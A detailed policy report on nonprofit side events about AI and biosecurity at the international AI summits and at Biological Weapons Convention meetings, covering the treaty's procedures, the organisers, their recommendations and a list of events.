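# Nonprofit side events on AI and biology at AI summits and Biological Weapons Convention meetings

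## AI summits, the Biological Weapons Convention and what a side event is

Side events on AI and biology are meetings that think tanks, universities and health-security centres hold alongside official diplomatic meetings. Since 2023 they have held them alongside the international AI summits and the Geneva meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons. Organisers call the subject AIxBio, meaning AI applied to the life sciences, including its benefits and its potential for misuse. Discussion at a side event is not part of the official negotiations or their record. Organisers choose these occasions to reach the people who attend them. Technology ministries and AI companies go to the summits, disarmament diplomats go to Geneva, and the two groups have had few chances to hear each other's concerns.

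### The concern about AI and biology

General chatbots, trained on much of the published scientific literature, might coach someone without laboratory training through work that used to need an expert. Biological design tools, models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, might help people who already have that training make something more harmful than what occurs in nature. In a video message to Convention delegates on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology hold great promise but also make it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

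The evidence on chatbots is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and the trial did not test how much current models help novices or how much any model helps trained biologists.

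Developers have been more worried about their own products. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. These classifications are a company's judgement about risk and do not measure harm done.

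### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India chaired the third in Paris in February 2025, and the fourth took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Leaders and ministers attend, along with executives of the large AI companies, researchers and some civil society groups. The summits usually produce a declaration. Signing is voluntary, and the United States and Britain did not sign the one in Paris.

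The AI summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host sets its own agenda. The titles reflect the change in focus, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online guide for diplomats and researchers, describes a programme built around "People, Planet, and Progress", with safe and trusted AI as one theme alongside others such as inclusion, economic growth and wider access to AI resources. An organisation that has persuaded one host to take biological risk seriously may have to start again with the next.

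### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer, keep or use biological or toxin weapons. The Convention has 189 States Parties, or member countries, according to a background paper by its secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025).

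The treaty also contains a promise. Under Article X, States Parties undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Some delegations regard economic sanctions and refusals of export licences as contrary to that promise, while others point to the difficulty of controlling materials that have both peaceful and hostile uses. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes this as a long-standing division. Any proposal to restrict a new technology, AI included, is likely to run into it. (CBW Events is the imprint of Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil society network. Much of the independent public record of these talks comes from him alone.)

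The Biological Weapons Convention has no international organisation to carry it out, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has an Implementation Support Unit with four staff, which sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and is funded entirely by the States Parties. The treaty also has no verification system. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol started in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. States Parties are also meant to file yearly reports on subjects such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most filed in a single year was 113.

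Review Conferences, held roughly every five years, take the main decisions. The ninth met in 2022 and the tenth is due in 2027. Between them a Meeting of States Parties convenes for three days each December to deal with budgets, membership and the calendar. The 2022 conference also created a Working Group, open to all States Parties, and gave it fifteen meeting days a year to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. UNODA's *BWC Meetings* lists its seven topics:

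- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness
- organisation, institutions and money

At Biological Weapons Convention meetings, AI fits most naturally under the topic of scientific and technological developments, since it has no topic of its own. Under the same topic, delegations are negotiating a standing science and technology mechanism to review new science and advise States Parties on it. AI has recently come up under verification too.

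The 2022 conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group did not. After the August 2026 session, CBW Events (2026) reported that, by the secretariat's calculation, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report in formal or informal talks, and that five working days were left. UNODA lists the last session for 7–11 December 2026.

The last few per cent matter because the group works by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up all the others. Delegations can formally vote, but they have preferred to keep talking. *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, a copy of an earlier Review Conference's rules that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, lets a simple majority settle questions of procedure. A two-thirds majority can settle a question of substance after the president has deferred the vote for 48 hours to seek agreement.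 Guthrie wrote in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft, and that two, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions.

### How a side event works in Geneva

Governments, UN bodies and nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) all hold side events. For the December 2025 meetings, organisers had to apply through an online form by 12 November. The diplomats from member countries who chair the meetings, known as office-holders, then had to approve the applications, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's information note for participants, *Seventh Session of the Working Group* (2025). Renovation work at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, left one room for all the side events that month.

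Official sessions run from 10:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00. Most side events are held between them, from 13:15 to 14:45, and a few start at 09:00. In *NGO Participation in meetings of global arms control treaties* (2007), a comparison of three weapons treaties, Guthrie wrote that the lunch slot lets delegates attend without leaving the building and queueing for security again. Only people accredited to the official meeting can get through security. He also wrote that BWC side events often drew more than 100 government participants, a useful but very old indication of the format's reach.

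UNODA lists twenty side events for the two-week Working Group session of December 2024. Governments organised or co-organised nine of them, international bodies such as the World Health Organization ran three, and NGOs, universities and science academies ran the other eight. Few of the listed events were about AI.

An NGO can also organise a side event with a government. In August 2026 UNODA listed Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as joint organisers of a briefing on mirror biology, the study of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two of the speakers, Grisselle Rodríguez of Panama and Peter Babigumira Ahabwe of Uganda, had been "Friends of the Chair" for science and technology, who helped the Working Group's chair look for common ground on that topic. Side events are less separate from the negotiations than the formal definition suggests, because some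 of the same people take part in both.

### What NGOs may do in the official meeting

NGOs and academic institutes have a limited formal role at Biological Weapons Convention meetings. To register, an organization sends the secretariat a letter naming its representatives, and a newcomer must also describe its earlier dealings with the UN on disarmament. Its representatives may then attend public sessions, but private meetings are for States Parties only. The rules of procedure entitle NGOs at the plenary, the full formal meeting, to ask for the documents, but do not mention any right to speak. Working papers are documents that governments formally submit to a meeting, so an NGO's idea can appear in one only if a government adopts it as its own.

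From 1996, delegations regularly suspended the formal plenary for a short session so that NGOs could make statements of five to eight minutes. They heard nineteen organisations this way at the 2011 Review Conference, according to UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference Concludes Second Day of General Debate* (2011).

That custom has since broken down at the annual Meeting of States Parties. In December 2023 Russia refused to accept a programme of work with time for NGO statements, arguing that the rules did not allow it. Nearly 40 delegations spoke, and all disagreed with Russia, according to BWPP's *The opening day of the BWC MSP* (2023), another of Guthrie's reports. Russia also argued that a statement by NATO at the 2022 Review Conference had already broken past practice on observers. States parties held no substantive discussion at either the 2023 or the 2024 meeting.

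The provisional programme for 2025 (United Nations, 2025) again included an "Informal session for NGO statements", on the Tuesday. The meeting could not adopt its programme or its rules, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), and it closed on Monday, the day it opened. Thirty NGOs and research institutes had registered and attended.

The side events went ahead, including one the United States held that same Monday on its proposal to use AI in verifying the Convention. An under secretary of state attended, and CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) singled out the event as a notable part of the day. When the plenary is stuck on procedure, a lunchtime side event may be the only substantive discussion in the building that NGOs can join. They cannot join the small informal consultations where delegations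 now do much of their bargaining over text.

### Side events at an AI summit

The summits have no equivalent rulebook. The host decides whether to invite outside events, what to call them and which to list, and these choices can change from year to year. An "official side event" at a summit is generally one that the host has put on its programme or allowed to use the summit's name. The label does not mean that the host agrees with the organiser or that delegates will attend.

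Many side events at AI summits take place elsewhere in the host city or days before the leaders arrive, and have their own guest lists. India spread its pre-summit events over several months. Others have no official status, such as the AI Fringe, held in London in the week of the Bletchley summit. Organisers at Biological Weapons Convention meetings in Geneva can count on delegates being in the same building at lunch, but those at a summit may have to persuade them to travel across town, and can end up with an audience of mostly other researchers.

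### The organisers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, calls its biological programme NTI | bio. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research centre in Baltimore. RAND is a large American policy research institute with a European arm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, works on extreme risks and mostly addresses the British government. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, grew out of NTI's work and promotes safeguards for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

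Some of the others are smaller or come from the AI side. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank on technology policy. INHR has worked in human-rights diplomacy in Geneva and now also runs informal international dialogues on AI. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance brought staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to brief Convention delegates in August 2026. In its notice for the event, the institute wrote that frontier AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse, which is a stronger claim than the trial with novices supports.

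Information about funding is patchy. Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has publicly disclosed grants to NTI, the Johns Hopkins center and RAND. It has long treated both advanced AI and engineered pandemics as priorities. Because the three organisations share this funder, their agreement with one another is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among groups with separate funders. Event notices seldom mention funding. An exception is UNODA's "Science for Diplomats" series, which the European Union funds. In August 2026 the series included a simulation of an AI-enabled outbreak, run with the nonprofit AI Safety Asia.

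NTI organises side events, and its *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that NGOs explain technical developments in terms delegations can act on, and that many delegations have too few people to follow every subject. The second point is easy to believe, since the treaty has seven topics under negotiation at once and a secretariat of four.

### Five levels of uptake

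A subject can reach an official agenda at any of five levels, from a passing mention to a lasting commitment. The Convention has an example of each, though most are about science in general rather than AI.

| Level | What counts | Example from the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A delegate, minister or chair raises the subject | On 17 August 2026 the Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, spoke of recent reports that people had used AI to design new viruses (CBW Events) |
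| Working paper or scheduled session | A government submits a document, or the timetable reserves time | The Working Group set aside 13 and 14 August 2025 for scientific and technological developments (CBW Events) |
| Chair's draft | The chair circulates text as a basis for agreement | Meyer's "rolling text" of 28 July 2025 had draft recommendations on all seven topics (BWC Implementation Support Unit) |
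| Adopted text | Governments agree on the words | In paragraph 19 of its final document, the 2022 Review Conference decided to work towards a science and technology mechanism (CBW Events) |
| Standing body | An institution exists, with a budget or a deadline | The 2006 Review Conference created the Implementation Support Unit (BWC Implementation Support Unit) |

The levels can be misleading. The count of 44 working papers from the December 2025 Meeting of States Parties overstates the activity there, because delegations were submitting in writing the speeches they had no chance to give. A chair's draft is also less settled than its percentages suggest. Delegations agree to its paragraphs *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole text, and if they don't, the paragraphs bind nobody. Even adopted text can lack detail. Negotiators reached consensus on Paragraph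 19 in 2022 only after removing more and more of its specifics.

The summits produce declarations instead of treaty text, and a country that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it. Standing bodies can also be set up much sooner. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute, at the first summit. The Convention's members have been discussing a science and technology mechanism in the Working Group since 2023 and do not yet have one.

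## Biosecurity events held beside the AI summits

Nonprofits held biosecurity events beside three of the first four AI summits, and apparently none beside the one in Seoul. The events were small. A workshop in Paris had about 25 participants, and the others were single sessions of an hour or two.

| Summit | Event | Organisers | Date and place | Official status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Launch of a report on AI and the life sciences | NTI | 30 October 2023, a hotel in central London | None; part of the AI Fringe |
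| Seoul | None known | – | – | – |
| Paris | Workshop on AI safety institutes and biology | NTI and RAND | 11 February 2025, Paris | "Official side event", according to NTI |
| Paris | Session on safety and security in the life sciences | Johns Hopkins and Pour Demain | 11 February 2025, École normale supérieure | Part of the university's own programme |
| New Delhi | Panel on AI safety and biosecurity in Asia | Atlantic Council and INHR, with AI Safety Asia | 18 February 2026, Le Méridien hotel | Part of the official programme, according to the registration form |

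### London, in the week of the Bletchley summit

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, with most of its talks at the British Library. Its organisers wanted to bring together industry, civil society and academia, including groups that had historically had little say, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023). NTI launched a report on the first day at a hotel in Russell Square. The invitation, NTI's *Report Launch*, describes a one-hour panel streamed on YouTube, with coffee beforehand and a reception afterwards.

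The panel had three speakers. James Diggans worked on biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order. Antonia Paterson managed work on responsible development at Google DeepMind, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham co-wrote the report. The invitation lists nobody from a government.

NTI's report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023) draws on interviews by its five authors with more than 30 people who worked on AI, biosecurity, biological research or the governance of new technology. It warns of wider access to known pathogens and of new, more harmful ones. Wheeler also pointed to laboratory automation, which she expected to advance quickly.

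The press release, NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, sets out six recommendations:

- create an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop and share guardrails, meaning built-in limits on what a model will do and for whom
- find a faster and more flexible way for national governments to oversee these tools
- put the most promising guardrails into wide use
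- pay for research into further guardrails
- strengthen controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical material
- use AI to prepare for and respond to pandemics

None of the six mentions the Biological Weapons Convention. Only the first includes a call for a new international body, which NTI later set up itself.

NTI also claims some influence on the summit. Its web page for the report, credited to the lead author, Sarah Carter, says the report "helped inform and was referenced in" the British government's discussion paper on the risks of advanced AI. The launch event cannot have had much to do with that. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government released the paper the week before the summit, and NTI held its launch only two days before the summit opened. The authors may well have shared their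 findings with officials earlier, in which case the credit belongs to the research and to private contacts. Influencing the paper was also a modest achievement, because the paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, says in its opening lines that it is not a statement of government policy.

Biosecurity was already on the summit's agenda by then. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) came out on 16 October, and the first roundtable in its *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* was about the misuse of advanced models, including risks to biosecurity. On the day of the launch, Jaime Yassif, who runs NTI's biological programme and co-wrote the report, said she was encouraged by the summit's agenda and by the Biden administration's executive order on AI, released that day, and noted that both had important biosecurity elements. NTI was publicising a concern that the host already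 shared.

### Seoul

The second, smaller summit followed only six months later, on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and technology ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it a "mini summit" in *The AI Seoul Summit* and noted that attendance and news coverage were both down.

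The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has no session on biosecurity and lists no side events. No nonprofit seems to have held a biosecurity event nearby either, although a private dinner or briefing might have left no public trace. The most likely reason is the summit's format. Organisers hold side events to meet delegates who have already travelled, and Digital Watch's *AI Safety Summit 2024* had announced that this summit would be mostly online. Organisers also had little time to plan, since the next full summit, in Paris, was less than a year away.

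The AI Global Forum and NTI's International AI-Bio Forum have similar names but were separate. South Korea's foreign ministry held the AI Global Forum, an all-day government conference about AI in general, on 22 May, in the same place as the ministers' meeting and with mostly the same participants. The International AI-Bio Forum, a body that NTI's 2023 report had called for, first met online on 10 and 11 April. NTI reported that more than 25 people took part, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria.

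Biosecurity came up briefly inside the Seoul summit. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke in the ministers' session. Tse wanted governments to agree on "red lines", meaning risks that no country should accept. Governments would then test models for early signs of approaching those lines and decide beforehand how to respond if a model crossed one. As a starting point, he cited the Bletchley summit's concern with disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. He also wanted the scientific report that the summits had commissioned to extend its section on dangerous uses of science beyond biology to chemistry and other fields. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng had helped to write the report.

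A short speech to ministers probably reached more decision-makers than any side event described here. But only the hosts could grant that access, and the speech was about AI risk generally, with biosecurity as one example.

The Seoul summit also made it clearer which officials biosecurity groups could invite to later events. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced plans for AI safety institutes like those in Britain and the United States. According to CSIS, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent for such institutes to form a network.

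### The NTI and RAND workshop in Paris

NTI and RAND designed their Paris workshop around those officials. They held it on 11 February 2025, the second and last day of the AI Action Summit, and NTI described it as an official side event. The organizers invited biosecurity experts and AI developers to discuss what role the institutes should play in governing AIxBio. Yassif chaired the workshop with Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center.

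The organisers had three aims:

- a shared framework for deciding when an AI system's abilities pose an unacceptable biological risk
- a research agenda for technical safeguards
- ways for the institutes to work together and share resources

The organizers sent out questionnaires beforehand and held a separate session on each aim. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions took part, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a summary on the institute's website.

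The published proceedings, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), describe the 25 participants as coming from "advanced industrial economies". Inviting people from these countries made sense for a meeting about safety institutes, since those were the countries that had them. But it left out most of the Convention's members, including those that object to export controls, so agreement among the participants is weak evidence of what Convention delegates might accept.

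The proposal with the most support was for "if–then" thresholds. Conventional risk assessment needs an estimate of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and nobody has good numbers for an outbreak started with AI's help. With an if–then rule, experts instead choose something they can measure and decide in advance what will happen if a model reaches a set level. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model matches trained virologists on a given set of laboratory problems, only users the developer has vetted will have access to that ability. The rule depends on the test, though, and people who agree on the principle may still disagree about which test to use and where to set the level.

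Participants in Paris do not seem to have agreed on thresholds. NTI had set out to develop a shared framework for them, but it later reported that participants had stressed the importance of technical experts agreeing on red lines and of building political support for them, which suggests that no agreement had yet been reached. RAND's summary records strong support for the if–then format but names no threshold.

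The proceedings also include recommendations on testing. Participants wanted researchers from different institutions to develop methods together and use safe stand-ins for dangerous experiments. They wanted tests to cover specialised biology tools as well as general models, and to include scenarios involving attacks on healthcare or public infrastructure. They also asked for ways for AI developers and biosecurity experts to share warnings without exposing private information.

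RAND's summary lists eight proposed actions, two of which concern diplomacy. One was to form "coalitions of the willing", in which interested governments and companies would go ahead without waiting for everyone else. The other was to find contact points for AI and biosecurity in organisations such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes. RAND does not name the Convention among these organisations and mentions it only as background, as one of several norms that predate current AI and are "not well-suited" to the problem. The workshop's proposals mostly bypassed the Convention, which is understandable given how hard its members find it to adopt even a timetable.

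The organisers' reports also contain some findings that suited the organisers. NTI wrote that staff of the safety institutes agreed that working with outside experts would help them. One option discussed was for the institutes to join NTI's own forum, by then called the AIxBio Global Forum. The proceedings record that participants found the RAND–NTI partnership valuable and wanted it to continue. All of this may be true, but it would be more persuasive coming from an institute.

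RAND published the proceedings on 24 September 2025, seven months after the workshop. This was too late for the Paris summit but almost five months before the next one.

### The session at the École normale supérieure

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Pour Demain held their session on the same day, from 13:00 to 15:00, at the École normale supérieure. The session, "Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences: Priorities for Safety & Security", was part of "AI in the City", the university's day of talks.

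This event had the most prominent list of speakers of any described here. ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the programme page, includes:

- Friederike Grosse-Holz of the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose models
- Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament
- Catherine Régis of Canada's AI safety institute
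- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI companies set up to work on safety
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI
- Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins center
- Sophie Peresson, who led the international standards project at IBBIS

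Several of these people could act on what they heard. The AI Office could ask companies about biological risk, and the companies were members of the Frontier Model Forum. A separate page on the university's site, ENS-PSL's *Tom Inglesby*, marks the session "No more seats available", which suggests demand but does not show how many people came or how big the room was.

The only detailed account of the discussion is an IBBIS post that Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has copied and summarised. Inglesby moderated a panel on the governance and model safety measures needed to prevent "high-consequence biological harms", meaning those on the scale of a pandemic. The panellists discussed whether experts and industry could draw up guiding principles that might later shape international norms. Peresson spoke about DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA check the sequence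 and the customer before filling an order. She pointed out that there was no globally harmonised standard for it.

Her point matters for AI because someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still has to get it made, and ordering the DNA is one of the few steps at which a company can refuse. If standards differ between countries, the buyer can look for a less careful supplier. NTI had made much the same recommendation in London fifteen months earlier.

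Neither the programme nor IBBIS's account mentions an agreed statement or a follow-up commitment, though the session may not have aimed for either. Its value would depend on how the speakers used the discussion afterwards, which is very hard for outsiders to trace.

### New Delhi

By 2026 biosecurity groups were pressing for attention to safety while the summits moved away from it. Before the leaders met in New Delhi on 19 and 20 February, Greg Butchello, a programme officer at NTI, wrote that AI and biology was an area that "still isn't getting the attention it needs". He added that since 2023 the world had turned away from safety and towards using AI's power for good. NTI campaigns on the subject and so has reason to call it neglected, but this was also a frank admission from a group that had taken its case to two of the previous three summits.

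Butchello made two requests of the summit. He wanted governments and science funders to give developers incentives to build safeguards into biological tools, because some developers would otherwise avoid safeguards for fear of causing delays or annoying users. He also wanted governments to regulate the tools nationally according to risk, with light supervision for most of them, and cited the EU's AI Act as a model. Both requests closely resemble recommendations in NTI's 2023 report, so they had evidently not been met yet.

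The proposals had more practical detail than before. NTI was testing a system for sharing information about AI-generated designs to help DNA companies screen orders for them. It was also promoting a compact under which research funders would require safeguards in the projects they funded and help cover the cost. Butchello also adapted the argument to India, the host. He wrote that its bioeconomy was worth $165 billion in 2024 and that it could build in safeguards from the start, whereas many richer countries had to add them later.

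INHR and the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, co-hosted a closed-door panel at a hotel from 9:00 to 11:00 on 18 February, the day before the leaders' meetings. In its registration form, *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia*, AI Safety Asia described the event as part of the summit's official programme and asked applicants whether they had a confirmed registration for the summit.

The planned speakers came from security and diplomacy as well as health. They included Eric Richardson, a former diplomat who heads INHR, which works in Geneva; Ravindra Singh Panwar, a lieutenant general at an Indian military think tank; and James Shinn, a former US assistant secretary of defense. Ishan Mehta of the Johns Hopkins center and P. T. Nhean, AI Safety Asia's director of biosecurity, were to cover biology.

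A registration form is good evidence of who planned to speak, but not of what they said or who attended. On 2 March, AI Safety Asia (2026) published a report on the summit that describes two sessions the group convened, one on how governments should handle cross-border AI crises and one to launch the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Neither was the biosecurity panel, but that may be only because others formally hosted it.

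Another session, on 20 February, is much better documented, though it is unclear whether a nonprofit organised it. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) has an automated transcript and summary of the hour-long session. The first speaker, who worked in biosecurity and had a background in disarmament, said he was no expert on AI. He said governments used to control biological risk by inspecting laboratories and tracking the transfer of materials, but with perhaps 1,500 AI design tools now available, more of the risky work happens on a computer before anyone enters a laboratory. He later added that making or altering a virus still takes physical facilities, so the older controls still serve a purpose.

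He proposed several layers of protection, none sufficient alone. In the transcript he calls this a "way of prevention", presumably a mishearing of "web of prevention", an established phrase in biological disarmament. He did not think a single authority in Delhi could supervise all of India's laboratories, and wanted to train the biosafety and information security officers who already worked in them. His remarks are a rare recorded case of someone bringing an idea from disarmament to an AI summit audience.

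The second speaker wanted developers to assess high-risk tools before release, since nobody can recall a tool once people have downloaded it. Researchers with the right credentials would still get full access for defensive work. But the speaker thought it would be a serious mistake to treat open-source software as dangerous in itself, because scientists in poorer countries depend on it. The Convention's members have a similar disagreement over Article X.

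The speaker also cited a study by SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, in which a language model did better than expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The trial with novices, by contrast, found no significant benefit. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. However, an if–then rule based on the virology test might already require action, while one based on the novice trial would not.

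According to the automated summary, a third speaker said that models trained mostly on Western data failed 20 to 30 per cent of biological safety tests relevant to Southeast Asia. A figure that high would need a published study to support it. The concern is reasonable, and it was unlikely to come up at the Paris workshop, whose participants all came from advanced industrial economies.

### Who was in the room

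Judging by the affiliations in the programmes, none of the named speakers at these events was a serving disarmament diplomat. The London panellists came from a DNA company, an AI company and a university. The speakers at the École normale supérieure were technology regulators, researchers and heads of institutes, and the New Delhi panel included a former diplomat. RAND and NTI's summaries of their workshop describe the 25 participants by type, without naming them, so a disarmament official could have been among them.

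The organisers therefore did better at bringing biosecurity specialists to AI people than at bringing the two sets of diplomats together. The organisers' own reports are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind, because they are written partly for funders and future partners, and the accounts from Paris include no objections from participants. A government document that took up a proposal from one of the events and credited it would be more convincing.

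### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It lists two priorities, which are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to encourage trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither mentions biology, but the second could cover it, and the office writes that it has kept the framework open enough to include new developments.

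Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. The ministry responsible for communications leads the work and the foreign ministry supports it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda.

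The location is the main attraction for biosecurity groups because many countries keep permanent disarmament delegations in Geneva. An organiser could invite these delegations to meet AI officials without asking them to travel. The timing is less helpful because recent Convention sessions have been in August and December, and the specialists who fly in from capitals for those may not be in Geneva in June.

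The Swiss authorities are running a series of events before the summit, called "Road to Geneva", which is open to civil society. Outside groups can also seek approval for their own events. The Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) at the Swiss university EPFL did so for a conference on 10 November 2026 about dependence on American and Chinese AI (C4DT, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

The other is direct advice to the planners. Two nonprofits, ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich, held a roundtable and an online consultation to help Switzerland prepare. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* names two Swiss officials among the moderators, one of them the foreign ministry's project lead for the summit. The consultation drew 55 submissions, 52 of them substantive. ICT4Peace reported the themes without attributing comments to anyone, and cautioned that the results were not a representative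 survey. With so few submissions, a handful of well-argued ones on biological risk could have stood out, and they would have reached the planners more than a year before most delegates arrive.

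## Events on AI held beside Biological Weapons Convention meetings

Organisers have held at least sixteen AI events for Convention delegates since December 2023, about four times the number of biosecurity events held beside the AI summits. Nonprofits ran six of the sixteen without a government or UN partner. Governments or UN bodies ran or co-organised eight, and the organisers of the other two are unknown.

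| Date | Event | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences | NTI |
| 6 December 2024 | Session on fast vaccine development | IBBIS and CEPI |
| 11 December 2024 | Trial of a scientific advisory body | InterAcademy Partnership |
| 17 December 2024 | Back to the Convention: Strategic Challenges and AI | Britain and the Harvard Sussex Program |
| 13 August 2025 | A Call to Action | NTI |
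| 26 November 2025 | Briefing on AI biodesign tools (online) | UNIDIR and the Convention's secretariat |
| 10 December 2025 | AIxBio Tools and Biological Weapons | Unknown |
| 11 December 2025 | AI and the BWC | Unknown |
| 11 December 2025 | Technological Opportunities for the Biological Weapons Prohibitions Regime | SIPRI and Britain |
| 12 December 2025 | Launch of recommendations for governments | INHR, with four co-sponsors |
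| 15 December 2025 | Modern Tools for Modern Threats | United States |
| 5 February 2026 | Briefing on frontier AI (online) | UNIDIR and the Convention's secretariat |
| 12 February 2026 | BWC Industry and AI | United States |
| 17 August 2026 | Outbreak Unknown, a simulation | UNODA and AI Safety Asia |
| 19 August 2026 | Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools | United States and Germany |
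| 20 August 2026 | Frontier AI and Emerging Biological Risk | Simon Institute |

The table includes any event whose title or published description mentions AI, even as one subject among several. It may be missing some events, because UNODA's page for the August 2025 session does not list side events.

### NTI's first session in Geneva

NTI presented its 2023 report in Geneva soon after launching the report in London. The session, *The Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, was probably held in December 2023. Its notice gives no date, but it describes the report as recent and lists the time in Central European Time, which Geneva uses only in winter. UNODA's list for December 2024 does not include the session.

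The Working Group met from 4 to 8 December that year. The United Nations' schedule, *BWC Side events* (2023), lists the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, in the same room at the same hour on the 7th. NTI therefore most likely held its session on 4, 5, 6 or 8 December, although it may have done so during the Meeting of States Parties the following week.

The session covered what AI tools could do in biology, what this meant for security and how governments might respond. It is the clearest case of a document going from a summit to the Convention, which took only five or six weeks. But none of the report's six recommendations mentions the Convention, so the speakers would have had to explain what delegates could do in response.

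### Counting the side events of December 2024

UNODA listed 20 side events for the December 2024 Working Group session. Two had descriptions that mentioned AI, and none had AI in its title.

IBBIS held one of the two on 6 December with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The event focused mainly on the "100 Days Mission", a plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat appearing. The organizers wanted to persuade security officials that the plan would also help against a deliberate attack. They had several other aims, including raising awareness of AI risks. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, held the other on 11 December. It presented a trial run of a scientific advisory body for the Convention, in which AI was the test topic.

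Johns Hopkins and NTI together organised five of the 20 events, and none of the five descriptions mentions AI. Johns Hopkins held sessions on international cooperation and on screening synthetic DNA orders, and one with Canada on disinformation about weapons of mass destruction. NTI presented essays on how to make biological weapons less attractive to states, and proposals for making biological research more transparent.

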